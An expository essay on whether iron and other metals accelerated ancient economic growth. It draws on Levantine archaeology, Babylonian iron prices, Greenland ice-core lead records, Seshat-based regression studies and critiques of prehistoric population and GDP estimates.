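The name "Iron Age" is misleading for the period's first two centuries. The archaeologist Naama Yahalom-Mack, quoted in the Armstrong Institute of Biblical Archaeology's *Is the Transition From Bronze to Iron Evidence of the United Monarchy?*, says that in Israel between 1200 and 1000 BC, iron was present only in small quantities as prestige items, while bronze remained the main metal for tools and weapons. In *The Transition from Bronze to Iron in Canaan*, Yahalom-Mack and Eliyahu-Behar counted iron and bronze objects from well-dated layers and placed the main expansion of iron use in the tenth and ninth centuries BC.

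Laboratory studies of early iron offer only weak support for the textbook explanation that iron replaced bronze because it was better. Macmillan's *Iron Technology*, for example, describes most iron as too brittle to be useful until about 1100 BC, when improved techniques gradually made iron weapons stronger and cheaper than bronze ones. Robert Maddin reported in 1982 that most of the iron objects he examined from three Cypriot sites of the 11th and 10th centuries BC contained carbon, and that smiths had probably quenched two of the knives, but another specialist has since questioned the evidence for quenching. In the southern Levant, most early steel has less than 0.3% carbon, so smiths were probably not trying to make it as hard as possible.

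On present evidence, reliable steel looks more like a result of iron's spread than its cause. A pick from Mount Adir in northern Israel once seemed to prove that smiths had mastered steel by the 12th century BC, because its maker had added carbon to the iron, quenched it and then gently reheated it to make it less brittle. Archaeologists now date the pick to the second century BC. The question is still open, partly because the hardened edge of a blade tends to rust away first.

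A competing theory held that smiths turned to iron because they ran out of bronze. In 1971 Anthony Snodgrass argued that bronze became scarcer in Greece between 1025 and 950 BC, as contact with Cyprus declined and iron became more common. Other scholars applied the idea to the whole eastern Mediterranean, where the collapse of several palace economies around 1200 BC had disrupted the trade in copper and tin. A clay tablet from the Greek palace of Pylos seemed to support the theory, since scholars read it as an order to gather temple bronze for weapons.

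The theory has lost support since the early 1990s. James Muhly, once an advocate of it, reinterpreted the Pylos tablet as referring to "ship" copper, which would mean the copper trade was still active. He also argued that Cyprus's copper industry had grown in the 12th century. In 1999 Jane Waldbaum pointed out that the proportion of tin in bronzes from Greece, Cyprus and the southern Levant had not fallen, although smiths short of tin would presumably have used less of it in each object. Brief local shortages may well have occurred, but they also happened before 1200 BC, and archaeologists could hardly detect them.

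A more convincing explanation for the Levant is that iron ore was available nearby. As the Egyptian and Hittite empires lost control, local rulers could get metal without depending on long-distance trade. On this view, iron spread partly because the political order had changed, which makes it harder to treat iron as the cause of any growth that followed.

The bronze industry also remained large and inventive. At Tell Hammeh in Jordan, smelters produced an estimated 50 to 100 kg of iron a year for about a century, probably working seasonally. In the same era, copper smelters at Khirbat en-Nahas, also in Jordan, left 50,000 to 60,000 tons of slag. Erez Ben-Yosef and colleagues found a "leap" in the region's copper technology in the late tenth century BC, according to Architexturez's *Technological progress in the Levant fits a 'punctuated equilibrium' model*. The two crafts could also share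 a workshop. *Direct evidence for the co-manufacturing of early iron and copper-alloy artifacts* (Erb-Satullo, Jachvliani and colleagues, 2020) examines a fortified hilltop in the Caucasus where people worked both metals. If production as a whole rose in these centuries, better copper smelting may be part of the reason.

### From forty times silver to a cheap arrowhead

Prices show how scarce iron was more directly than counts of objects do. In the early second millennium BC, Old Assyrian traders priced iron at up to 40 times its weight in silver. It was still a luxury in Mesopotamia several centuries later. *A Middle Assyrian Fragment Mentioning Iron from Kassite Nippur* describes a tablet that lists iron among the metals for precious objects, and other texts suggest that only elites had access to it between the 13th and 10th centuries BC.

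By the seventh century BC, Babylonian temples were handling iron in bulk. A tablet of 628 BC from the city of Uruk, summarised in the online database NaBuCCo, records that one smith held two talents of iron (about 60 kg), half of it as nails. At the highest Old Assyrian price, this iron would have been worth 2.4 tonnes of silver.

*Economy and Status of the Metallurgist According to Babylonian Texts* (Joannès, 2026) translates a record of payments to an ironsmith, Arad-Gula, in 544 BC. He received two shekels of silver for 60 arrowheads. A shekel weighed about 8.3 grams, so each arrowhead cost about 0.28 grams of silver. The tablet doesn't record the arrowheads' weight, but if each weighed 5 grams, finished iron cost about one eighteenth of its weight in silver, roughly 700 times less than the highest Old Assyrian price. Even if each weighed only one gram, iron had become more than 140 times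 cheaper.

The comparison is rough. The temple may have supplied the iron and paid Arad-Gula only for his work, in which case the full cost was higher. The older figure is the top of a range, and scholars still disagree about which Assyrian words meant smelted iron, meteoritic iron or an iron mineral. Silver may also have become more plentiful in the meantime, which would raise prices in silver and hide part of iron's fall in price. But the fall is so large that iron almost certainly became much cheaper.

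A 700-fold fall in the price of iron did not even double farmers' living standards. Nobody had ploughed with iron when it cost more than silver, so the gain depended on how iron tools compared with the ones farmers already had. Suppose bronze tools make up 2% of a farm's yearly costs, and iron ones cost half as much and work equally well. Switching saves the farm 1% of its yearly costs, which is a small level effect. For a larger gain, iron had to let people do something they couldn't do before, such as clear heavier woodland or farm tougher soil.

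### Did cheap iron reach the farmers?

Childe believed that cheap iron tools became available to almost everyone, helped farmers clear land and spread cultivation, and so allowed populations to grow. Later writers called iron the "democratic metal". This argument combines two claims, one about who had the tools and one about how the tools affected harvests and population.

Babylonian temple records support part of the claim about access. Joannès shows that the ironsmiths in these records mainly made and repaired farming tools, including hoes, spades, ploughshares and sickles. One delivery in 548 BC contained nine spades of about 730 grams each. At the highest Old Assyrian price for iron, one of these spades would have cost about 29 kg of silver.

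But the farm workers who used these tools didn't own them. The temple handed them out for particular jobs, took them back and had its smiths repair them. It had done the same with bronze tools in the early second millennium BC. Iron therefore replaced bronze in an existing system, and the gain in the fields depended on how much better or cheaper an iron hoe was than a bronze one. Nearly all the records come from temples, though. Some independent smiths worked in the towns and countryside, and their customers may well have owned their tools.

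States hoarded iron too. Nineteenth-century excavators at Khorsabad, an Assyrian capital of the late eighth century BC, found a store of iron they estimated at about 160 tonnes. Tell Hammeh's smelters would have needed at least 1,600 years to make that much. Book and Sword's *The Iron of Khorsabad* (2019) argues against the idea that village smiths were self-sufficient and made everything. Where people had more than a few kilograms of metal each, a few centres with good access to raw materials or customers dominated most metal trades.

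Iron eventually became an everyday material in some places. At Kerkenes, a short-lived Anatolian city of the seventh and sixth centuries BC, archaeologists found farm tools and nails as well as arrowheads. The claim about access is therefore reasonable for the middle of the first millennium BC, but 1200 BC is much too early. The claim about harvests needs different evidence, such as pollen showing that woodland was cleared, or settlements spreading onto soils that farmers had previously avoided. These changes would need to date from the time when iron tools became common in that district.

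### Iron without a bronze age

In most of Africa south of the Sahara, people went from stone tools to iron without a bronze age. Nubia is an exception, and some people in what are now Mauritania and Niger worked copper early. Macmillan lists present-day Nigeria among the places where people invented iron smelting independently. Many archaeologists accept this, while others think knowledge of smelting came from the north. Egypt adopted smelted iron late, which makes it a less likely source for the earliest West African iron.

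Iron working was established in parts of West and Central Africa during the first millennium BC. More exact dating is difficult because many of the radiocarbon dates fall on the Hallstatt plateau, which affects Africa as well as Europe. Claims of smelting in the second or third millennium BC remain disputed, often because the dated charcoal could be older than the furnace.

Sub-Saharan Africa is one of the best places to look for evidence of whether iron caused an acceleration, because the step from stone to iron was potentially much larger than the step from bronze to iron. A farmer in the Congo basin who replaced a stone axe with an iron one probably gained more than a Babylonian worker who replaced a bronze spade with an iron one.

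The timing gives only limited support so far. Lima and colleagues put the break in West Africa's radiocarbon record at 1950 BC, about a thousand years or more before iron was well established there. Speakers of Bantu languages had also begun spreading from the borderlands of Nigeria and Cameroon before they had iron, so iron can't have started their expansion, though it may have helped them clear forest and settle new land later. But growth through migration is weak evidence of an acceleration, as it was for the early American foragers.

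### Metal pollution in Greenland's ice

Ancient smelters sent metal into the air, and the wind carried some of it to Greenland, where it fell with the snow. Scientists can date the layers of ice by counting or modelling them, then measure how much metal each contains. This gives them a record of production that doesn't depend on which mines or graves archaeologists have found.

*History of ancient copper smelting pollution during Roman and Medieval times* presents a seven-thousand-year ice record in which copper rises above its natural level only from about 500 BC. That is some 4,500 years after the first smelting in the Balkans, and centuries after iron had spread through the Near East. The rise therefore marks when the copper industry became large and dirty enough to raise copper levels in the ice. The pollution probably came mainly from Europe and China, so the rise reflects more than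 one economy.

Lead left a clearer trace. *Greenland Ice Evidence of Hemispheric Lead Pollution Two Millennia Ago* reports lead at about four times its natural level from 500 BC to AD 300. *Ice pack reveals Romans' air pollution* puts the total that fell on Greenland during those eight centuries at about 400 tons, or 15% of the fallout from some 60 years of leaded petrol. Ancient lead fallout per year was therefore about one ninetieth of that from petrol.

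Much of this lead came from the production of silver. Smelters obtained silver from galena, a lead ore, and also used lead to separate silver from other metals. States needed the silver for coins, including the Roman denarius. The amount of lead in the ice is a rough measure of this industry:

lead in the ice = lead smelted × share lost to the air × share carried to Greenland + natural lead

If smelters lost less lead as fumes, or if mining moved to a place where less of the lead blew to Greenland, the lead in the ice would fall even if output stayed the same. The opposite changes would look like growth in output. The equation also has no separate term for iron smelting or farming, which together probably mattered far more to most people's lives than silver did.

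Yearly estimates of European lead emissions from 1000 BC to AD 800 follow political history closely. Emissions rose as the Phoenicians, seafaring traders from the coast of Lebanon, expanded across the Mediterranean. Emissions rose faster as Carthage and then Rome enlarged their mines, mainly in Spain and Portugal. They fluctuated with wars and political unrest during the Roman Republic and peaked under the Roman Empire.

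The scientists who made these estimates see them as a sign of sustained economic growth during the empire's first two centuries. This is plausible, since mining on that scale needed food, transport and buyers. But many regional booms in the radiocarbon record lasted at least that long before they collapsed. Lead emissions plunged during two great plagues in the second and third centuries AD, while the silver content of Roman coins also fell. Emissions then stayed low for more than 500 years, although people across Europe kept using iron.

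## Statistical comparisons of many past societies

The lead in Greenland's ice follows the fortunes of a few Mediterranean powers, so it can't show whether metal had similar effects elsewhere. Comparing many societies can help, because farming, iron and cavalry reached different regions at different times. If several regions changed in the same way after a technology arrived, local circumstances are a less likely explanation. The largest such comparisons use Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information about past societies.

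### How Seshat turns history into numbers

Seshat's basic unit is the polity, any politically independent community from a single village to an empire. Its compilers chose 35 areas, each about 100 km across, in ten regions of the world. Each region has at least one area where large states appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. For each area, the compilers record which polity occupied it at each century mark and what that polity was like. The studies by Peter Turchin's team described below cover 373 polities between 9600 BC and AD 1900.

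Some entries are numbers, such as a polity's population, and others are yes-or-no answers, such as whether it had written records. The evidence is often indirect. Researchers convert "present" to 1, "inferred present" to 0.9, "inferred absent" to 0.1 and "absent" to 0 (Miranda and Freeman, 2020, *The two types of society*). A kingdom that an expert judges probably had roads therefore scores nearly as high as one whose roads have been excavated.

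Miranda and Freeman also rechecked an earlier Seshat result. In 2018, Turchin and colleagues had reported that a single measure of complexity accounted for 77% of the variation among past societies. Miranda and Freeman corrected typing errors in the databank, filled its gaps by a different method and got 68%. The main pattern remained, but they were testing the statistics, not the experts' judgements behind the data, and any mistakes in those judgements would have affected both results.

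Gaps in the data have already led to one retraction. In 2019 *Nature* published a Seshat study which reported that complex societies came before belief in gods who punish immoral behaviour. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* (Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos, 2026), Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that most of the relevant entries were missing, and that the study had treated missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them. The result reversed when only the observed data were used, and the study was retracted in 2021.

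The later studies handle gaps by multiple imputation. A program fills each gap with a plausible value guessed from the existing entries, and repeats this many times so that the final result reflects the uncertainty of the guesses. This is much better than treating "unknown" as "absent", but the guesses are more accurate for some variables than others. When Miranda and Freeman tested their version on known values, it explained 95% of the variation in what kinds of texts a society had, but only 58% of the variation in territory.

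### Using one century to predict the next

Large states tend to have both advanced weapons and productive farms. A simple correlation can't show whether weapons helped states to grow, or large states could afford more weapons. Turchin's team therefore uses dynamic regression, which relates conditions in one century to the outcome in the next. Leaving out some terms, the equation is

Y next century = a + (b × Y now) + (g × X now) + error

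Here Y is the outcome, such as the size of a state, and X is a possible cause, such as cavalry. The term b × (Y now) accounts for large states usually remaining large. The coefficient g then shows whether areas with cavalry had larger states a century later than areas without it whose states started at the same size.

This rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but not a hidden cause. If trade routes brought first cavalry and then better administration, cavalry would predict larger states even if administration alone made them larger. The equation also can't show which of two events in the same century came first.

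Societies also aren't independent. Italy and France both inherited technologies from Rome, so they provide less evidence than two independent cases would. To account for this, the researchers add one term for nearby areas and another for related languages. The language term gives full weight to areas that share a language, half to those whose languages are closely related and a quarter to those in the same broad family. Language is a reasonable stand-in for shared history, though people can inherit a technology from an empire without inheriting its language.

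### Iron, cavalry and the spread of weapons

In *Rise of the war machines* (2021), Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues used this method to study why some areas had more military technology than others. They recorded whether each polity used each of 46 technologies, including metals, projectiles, armour, transport animals and fortifications, and combined the answers into one score. A technology counted if people used it on a significant scale, whether they had invented or copied it.

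The best predictor of a rising military score, apart from the score a century earlier, was a combined measure of iron and cavalry. Other things being equal, an area one standard deviation (a unit of spread) higher on this measure had a military score 0.047 standard deviations higher a century later. The equivalent figure was 0.039 for world population, 0.027 for closeness to the Silk Roads (used as a proxy for connectedness) and 0.020 for farm yields, though the effect of farm yields disappeared in some of the checks. These figures are small because they cover a single century. Most of each century's gain carries over to the next, so the effects build up.

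The model includes world population because a larger population may contain more inventors. But all 35 areas share the same figure in any century, and that figure mostly rises over time. Anything else that rose worldwide could have predicted the score about as well, and Turchin and colleagues accept that some other factor correlated with population may be responsible.

A polity's own population, territory and institutions had no detectable effect on its adoption of military technology, which suggests that the growth of states did not drive the spread of weapons. The Arabian Peninsula, for example, adopted much of the Eurasian military package around AD 300, when its polities were still fairly small.

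The effects of iron and cavalry are hard to separate because the two spread across much of Afro-Eurasia at about the same time. A regression therefore has few cases where one was present without the other, a problem statisticians call collinearity. Turchin and colleagues first tested each factor separately and found effects of similar strength. They then added the two, so that an area scored 0 with neither, 1 with only one and 2 with both. The sum predicted military technology better than either factor alone.

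Adding iron and cavalry together is a sensible way to measure their joint effect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of iron. It treats iron without horses as exactly equivalent to horses without iron. The separate results don't isolate the effect of iron either, because if a regression includes only iron, the estimate for iron will include some of the effect of cavalry.

The military score also risked circularity because it included metals and animals, so an area that acquired iron and horses would score higher almost by definition. Turchin and colleagues therefore rebuilt the score from projectiles, hand-held weapons, armour and fortifications alone, and got essentially the same results. Iron and cavalry seem to have come before other military changes, such as better armour.

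Yet the leading areas show little sign of an acceleration. Their scores rose at an almost steady pace after the fourth millennium BC, while latecomers sped up as they caught up. The score counts items on a fixed list, so its pace is not an economic growth rate. Still, the scores show that the strong result for iron in the regression is compatible with a fairly smooth path in the leading areas.

### Seventeen explanations for large states

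*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) used similar methods to test 17 possible causes of the growth of states. They included farm yields, the age of farming, irrigation, markets, money, class divisions, storable grain, religious beliefs and military technology. The outcomes were the scale of a polity, the number of levels in its hierarchies and the sophistication of its government. Scale combined the polity's population, territory and largest settlement size.

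The researchers compared all 131,072 possible combinations of 17 causes using the Akaike information criterion, a score that favours models that fit the data well with few terms. The best models combined farming with warfare. Iron and cavalry had by far the strongest statistical support for all three outcomes (p < 0.000001). Higher farm yields also predicted increases in all three. The general military score helped to predict hierarchy and government, but its effect on scale was not statistically significant.

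By the usual rule, a model that scores ten points worse than the best one has essentially no support. The best models that replaced warfare with public services, trade or administration, alongside farming, scored 23 to 63 points worse than the best model overall. Turchin and colleagues conclude that such institutions probably helped to maintain large states but didn't drive their growth.

The published equation for scale makes it possible to compare the effects:

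Scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × Scale − 0.04 × Scale² + 0.10 × Yield + 0.00002 × Age + 0.16 × IronCav

Yield is in tonnes per hectare, Age is the number of years since people in the area adopted farming, and IronCav is the combined score from 0 to 2. One unit of Scale represents a tenfold difference in size, so an increase of 0.16 multiplies size by 10^0.16, or about 1.45.

| Difference between two otherwise identical areas | Extra size after one century |
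|---|---|
| Farm yields one tonne per hectare higher | 26% |
| Farming 1,000 years older | 5% |
| Either iron or cavalry present | 45% |
| Both iron and cavalry present | 109% |

The equation for scale explains about 90% of the variation, but much of that is because states tend to stay about the same size from one century to the next. Without the terms for past values, the models for the three outcomes still explained 58% to 71%. Turchin and colleagues also fitted the models to part of the data and predicted the rest with similar accuracy. An effect this strong on three outcomes is unlikely to be due to chance, even though a search through so many combinations can turn up chance patterns.

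A more serious problem is the small number of independent cases. According to Turchin and colleagues, people on the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, and it spread from there to the rest of the world. They see this as an advantage, because these people had no state, so large states can't have caused the invention. But the databank therefore records a single spread of cavalry rather than dozens of independent cases. Anything else that spread across Eurasia by a similar route at a similar time could explain the result instead. The 17 candidates include several such things, among them money and writing, which strengthens the result but doesn't rule out causes that nobody coded.

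### The time between a technology and an empire

The time lags suggest that cavalry mattered more than iron. Turchin and colleagues found that very large empires arose three or four centuries after cavalry appeared in each major part of Eurasia, while the interval between iron and such empires varied much more. They conclude that cavalry is the better predictor, which makes the combined measure weaker evidence for an effect of iron.

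Their historical examples support a similar conclusion. After the Spanish brought horses to North America in the 16th century, the Comanche used them to dominate the southern Great Plains by the 18th. The Aztecs, who had neither horses nor iron, ruled from a capital of at least 150,000 people but controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. Turchin and colleagues attribute the small territory to the difficulty of moving soldiers and supplies on foot. The Incas didn't smelt iron either, but they had llamas to carry loads and built a far larger empire. These cases help explain the size of empires, but they are much weaker evidence about how fast people's output grew.

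Farming worked far more slowly. Turchin and colleagues measured how long a state of at least 100,000 square kilometres took to appear in 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BC. The most common interval was about 2,000 years. In 23% of the regions no such state had formed by AD 1500, so farming alone was not enough to produce one.

### A larger state is not a faster economy

A state can grow by conquest without anybody producing more. Suppose ten neighbouring states have equal territory and a million people each, and one conquers the rest. It now has ten times the population and territory, but the region has the same number of people as before, or fewer if many died in the wars. Seshat would record a large increase in scale even though the region's economy had not grown.

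Even if we treat scale as a rough measure of economic size, the 2022 equation describes a level effect. The negative term, −0.04 × Scale², slows growth as a state gets larger, so scale settles at a level that depends on farming, iron and cavalry. With yields fixed at one tonne per hectare and the age of farming fixed at 5,000 years, scale settles at about 4.8 without iron and cavalry and at 6.1 with both. This is roughly a 22-fold increase in size, though the figure is very approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

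A state doubles in size in the first century after iron and cavalry arrive. It completes about 70% of its growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, within four centuries and about 96% within ten. At the long-term rate of 0.04% a year found among American foragers, a population would grow by only half in those ten centuries. Unless population growth was many times faster, most of a 22-fold increase would have to come from states absorbing one another.

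The age of farming is the only term in this example that keeps rising indefinitely. If it is allowed to rise again, another thousand years of farming increases the settled size by about 28% before iron and cavalry arrive but by only about 17% afterwards, so growth is, if anything, slower once the burst has ended. This is partly because the equation treats iron and cavalry as a fixed addition. But the historical record looks similar. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the largest empires grew quickly in the first millennium BC and then stayed at around 3 million square kilometres for nearly 2,000 years, until gunpowder.

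Iron could still have raised economic growth in ways these studies miss. Turchin and colleagues note that iron tools also improved harvests. To test whether iron raised growth, a researcher would need to replace scale with an outcome such as regional population or yields, and check whether it kept growing faster long after iron arrived.

### How Turchin answers the critics

Historians have objected that a few variables can't capture events that depended on particular people and accidents. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos report Turchin's reply that individuals can be unpredictable while large populations still follow regular patterns, just as the laws of thermodynamics arise from the disorderly motion of molecules. This is a fair answer to the claim that history has no regularities, but it doesn't help decide whether a particular regularity is causal.

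In the 2021 study, Turchin's team wrote that their method was not enough to support absolute claims about causes, and called for further tests with other factors and methods. Turchin sounded more confident after the 2022 study, when Complexity Science Hub's *The Seshat Project Helps to Single Out Those Theories on Socio-Political Evolution* quoted his hope of putting theories that fail when tested against the historical record "to bed, once and for all". The earlier caution fits the evidence better, since a correct theory can fail if the variable standing in for it is a poor measure.

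Turchin's 2025 book, *The Great Holocene Transformation*, extends the argument beyond warfare to the question of why 99.9% of people now live in large societies organised as states. Its central concern is still how societies are organised, not how fast their economies grow. Archaeologists, economists and specialists in the origins of states published responses in 2026. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos count them among the critics who question whether patterns across a sample of societies can support Turchin's causal conclusions.

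Independent data would best answer these critics, but little exists. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos found 127 works in cliodynamics, Turchin's name for his field. Turchin was an author of about 35% of them, and 30% engaged with the Seshat databank. When studies share a databank, their agreement is weaker support than agreement among the same number of independent studies.

### Where farming was old

*Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) used maps of empires instead of Seshat's polities. It divided Africa and Eurasia into squares about 100 km wide and counted how often each square lay inside a large state between 1500 BC and AD 1500. Large states were more common in places where people had farmed for longer, and in places closer to the Eurasian steppe, where mounted raiders made warfare more intense.

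Currie and colleagues found that land naturally better for farming did not have more large states. They estimated what the climate and soil would allow, while the 2022 study estimated what farmers actually harvested, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Harvests also depend on tools, crops and government, and the 2022 study found some evidence that better-organised governments raised yields.

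Currie and colleagues think that how long a region had farmed mattered because people needed many generations to develop the norms and institutions that hold a large society together. Alternatively, states may have spread outwards from the places where the first ones arose, many of which had farmed early. When the researchers added distance from the empires of 1500 BC to their model, it became the strongest predictor. The effect of the steppe shrank noticeably, but how long a region had farmed kept most of its effect.

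This is reasonable evidence that farming had consequences that built up over thousands of years, but it can't show that farming itself kept speeding things up. Within any one place, the age of farming increases by one year every year, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of everything else that accumulates with time.

### Growing larger, then keeping records

Shin and colleagues asked whether societies develop in phases, whereas the studies discussed so far look for causes that work the same way at every stage. They separated Seshat's measures of size from its measures of information processing, such as writing, texts and money, and tracked how the balance between the two changed as societies became more complex.

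At first, polities mostly grew in size. Beyond what Shin and colleagues call the Scale Threshold, their writing, money and record-keeping improved faster than their size grew. Upper Egypt was near this point around 3600 BC, and the Paris Basin around 400 BC. Beyond a second point, the Information Threshold, polities again mostly grew in size. Susiana, in what is now Iran, was near that point around 3000 BC.

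Shin and colleagues suggest that a polity can grow only so far before it needs better ways to handle information. This may help explain why the Americas developed differently, since most societies there did not have the same surge in writing and money. Susiana reached the second threshold some two millennia before iron became common.

The 2022 study found only weak support for information systems as a driver of state growth. An effect confined to one stage of development could easily disappear in an average over all stages, so this is not a decisive objection. But the pattern Shin and colleagues describe is also an average, and individual societies took quite varied paths between the thresholds. They also warn that societies may look increasingly alike at the top of the range only because Seshat's list of features runs out. A society that already has writing, coins and a postal service can't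 score higher for inventing better ones.

The societies in the Seshat databank fall into two clusters, one simple and one complex. Shin and colleagues concluded that the clusters were probably a statistical artefact, caused by combining histories that begin at different dates and different levels of complexity. Such clusters can therefore appear even if no individual society jumped suddenly from one stable form to another.

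### Technology in 1000 BC and income today

Economists have compared ancient technology with modern wealth. Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010), in *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, recorded which technologies people used in 1000 BC, AD 1 and AD 1500 in the territories of more than 100 modern countries. They checked for 12 technologies at the two earlier dates, including writing, the wheel and iron tools, and for 24 in AD 1500. They averaged the results within each sector, such as transport or the military, and then across sectors.

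Countries that were ahead in technology at one date tended to be ahead at the next, even after allowing for differences between continents. Technology in AD 1500 also predicted income today. The link was stronger when Comin and colleagues adjusted for ancestry, giving the United States, for instance, mostly the scores of the places its population came from. This suggests that people carried the advantage with them when they migrated.

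Technology in 1000 BC predicted modern income in only some versions of the analysis, so the result is much weaker than the title "Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?" might suggest. The working paper by Comin and colleagues said that technology at that date mattered "in some plausible specifications", while the published article says that the link is not robust.

The coding is also crude, as they acknowledge. A technology counts as present whether a whole country used it or only a few people did, so the data don't separate iron's appearance from its spread. If several cultures lived within a modern border, the country gets the score of the most advanced one, so larger countries, which contain more cultures, have a better chance of a high score.

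Comin and colleagues argue that the persistence arises because existing technology makes new technology easier to adopt. People who already work metal, for example, can more easily build machines that need metal parts. The same pattern could arise if some places had lasting advantages, such as better institutions. To check for this, they removed each country's average level of technology and compared sectors within countries. Sectors that had been ahead still tended to stay ahead, which supports their explanation.

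Other evidence suggests that early leads eventually fade. *Another, Simpler Look* compares economic complexity, income and city size in eight to eleven regions over up to 10,000 years, and finds that the regions' rankings stay fairly stable only for limited periods. According to *How Nations Get Ahead* in The Wilson Quarterly, Comin and colleagues say that technology now develops and spreads much faster, so their results don't predict the future.

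Even a perfectly stable ranking would not be evidence for or against acceleration. The early adopters could have stayed ahead whether iron doubled every country's growth rate within a few centuries or gave every country a one-time gain and left its growth rate unchanged.

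## Where the figures for prehistoric world output come from

Economists and forecasters usually measure how fast the world economy grew using estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Some of these series go back a million years. If accurate, they would show whether growth sped up as farming, copper and iron spread, but their figures for prehistory depend almost entirely on estimates of population.

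### From an atlas to a measure of output

Most of the population figures come from *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) uses the atlas's figures for 10,000 BC to AD 1900 and mostly United Nations figures after that. For dates before 10,000 BC, it uses a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey.

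According to Kremer, McEvedy and Jones had only archaeology and anthropology to go on for the atlas's figures before about 200 BC. For later dates, they added up other authors' estimates for separate regions, which are based mainly on historical sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses.

The economist J. Bradford De Long then turned population into output. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C*, compared population growth with income per person from the early 19th century to about the Second World War. Each extra percentage point of yearly population growth went with an extra $1,165 of income per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. De Long assumed that the same straight line held in prehistory. One version of his series puts income at about $340 when population is barely growing, so the relation is roughly

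income per person = $340 + $1,165 × population growth in % a year

and world output is this income multiplied by population. De Long prefers a version with incomes only about a quarter as high before 1800, to allow for all the new kinds of goods invented since, but its prehistoric growth rates are almost the same.

The output series therefore contains no separate evidence of what people produced, and any error in the population figures carries over into it. De Long also extended his straight line beyond the range of growth rates he fitted it to. World population grew by 0.4% to 1.3% a year in the period he used for the fit, but by less than 0.14% a year in every prehistoric interval. In Ashraf and Galor's Malthusian model, population growth of 0.04% a year goes with income about 1% above its resting level, whereas De Long's line puts income 14% above it.

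De Long also reports a version that holds income per person constant before 1500, so output grows as fast as population. The choice between versions affects estimated output growth much less than the population figures do. In the version where income varies, income per person rises by about a quarter between 5000 and 1000 BC, while population rises tenfold.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson kept De Long's series from 10,000 BC onwards and replaced the figures for earlier dates, which he described as forty-year-old speculations from a single source. AI Impacts also extrapolates from De Long's figures in *Historical economic growth trends*, though it acknowledges that it had not analysed them in depth.

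### Growth rates from 10,000 BC to AD 1

The table gives the yearly growth rates that follow from Kremer's population figures, and the output growth that follows from De Long's.

| Interval | Population (millions) | Population growth per year | Doubling time | Output growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 15,500 years | 0.007% |
| 5000–4000 BC | 5 to 7 | 0.034% | 2,060 years | 0.040% |
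| 4000–3000 BC | 7 to 14 | 0.069% | 1,000 years | 0.073% |
| 3000–2000 BC | 14 to 27 | 0.066% | 1,060 years | 0.064% |
| 2000–1000 BC | 27 to 50 | 0.062% | 1,120 years | 0.074% |
| 1000–500 BC | 50 to 100 | 0.139% | 500 years | 0.154% |
| 500–200 BC | 100 to 150 | 0.135% | 510 years | 0.071% |
| 200 BC–AD 1 | 150 to 170 | 0.062% | 1,110 years | 0.043% |

Population growth doubles after 4000 BC, when people in the Near East were moving from copper towards bronze, and more than doubles after 1000 BC, as iron was becoming common.

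The largest step, though, comes at 5000 BC, when population growth rises more than sevenfold, about 4,000 years after people in the Fertile Crescent began domesticating crops. The earliest known copper smelting dates from the same time as the step, but it took place in a few villages in the Balkans and can't have multiplied the growth rate of the whole world.

The step up in growth at 1000 BC doesn't last. Population growth stays high for eight centuries, falls back to 0.062% by the last two centuries BC, and averages only 0.044% over the first millennium AD. In De Long's output figures, the faster growth ends by 500 BC. Even taken at face value, the figures show no lasting acceleration that could be attributed to iron. The step at 4000 BC is a better candidate for a lasting acceleration, because growth stays above 0.06% for the next three thousand years.

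Each step depends heavily on a single population estimate. If 8.4 million people were alive in 4000 BC instead of 7 million, population grew by 0.051% a year in both the millennium before and the millennium after, so there is no step. If 65 million people were alive in 1000 BC instead of 50 million, growth was steady at about 0.087% a year from 2000 to 500 BC.

Errors of 20% or 30% are small by the standards of this subject. De Long says the long-run population estimates he found are close together, except for one author's figure for about 5000 BC, which is some eight times the others. He adds that this agreement doesn't make them correct. Deevey's figure for 4000 BC, which Kremer reprints in an appendix, is 86.5 million, more than twelve times the one in the table. On Deevey's figures, population grew by 0.070% a year between 8000 and 4000 BC and by only 0.011% a year from then until AD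 1, whereas on McEvedy and Jones's figures the growth rate doubles at 4000 BC.

### One paragraph for 9,600 years

Ben Garfinkel (not the archaeologist who described the copper awl from Tel Tsaf) concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* (2020) that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC ultimately come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Six of the eight intervals in the table fall entirely within that period, including both that seem to show an effect of metal.

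The population figures look more like rough estimates than measurements. From 4000 BC they run 7, 14, 27, 50 and 100 million, each double or nearly double the one before. Someone who believed that population doubled about every thousand years, and then faster as classical civilisation approached, could have written them down without any evidence from 2000 BC.

Kremer considered whether McEvedy and Jones had built a theory into their data. If they had one, he thought, it was that population rises after a major technological change such as farming, then levels off until the next round of inventions. This didn't worry him, because he was testing a theory of continuous acceleration, and a bias towards steps would count against it. But that bias would be an especially serious problem for anyone asking whether farming, copper or iron raised growth. If McEvedy and Jones raised their estimates where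 they knew of an important invention, we can't use those estimates to show that the invention mattered.

### Guesses after the birth of Christ

The evidence improves after 400 BC, but only slightly for most of the world. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) calls the pre-1500 figures in McEvedy and Jones's atlas little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones were open about this, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

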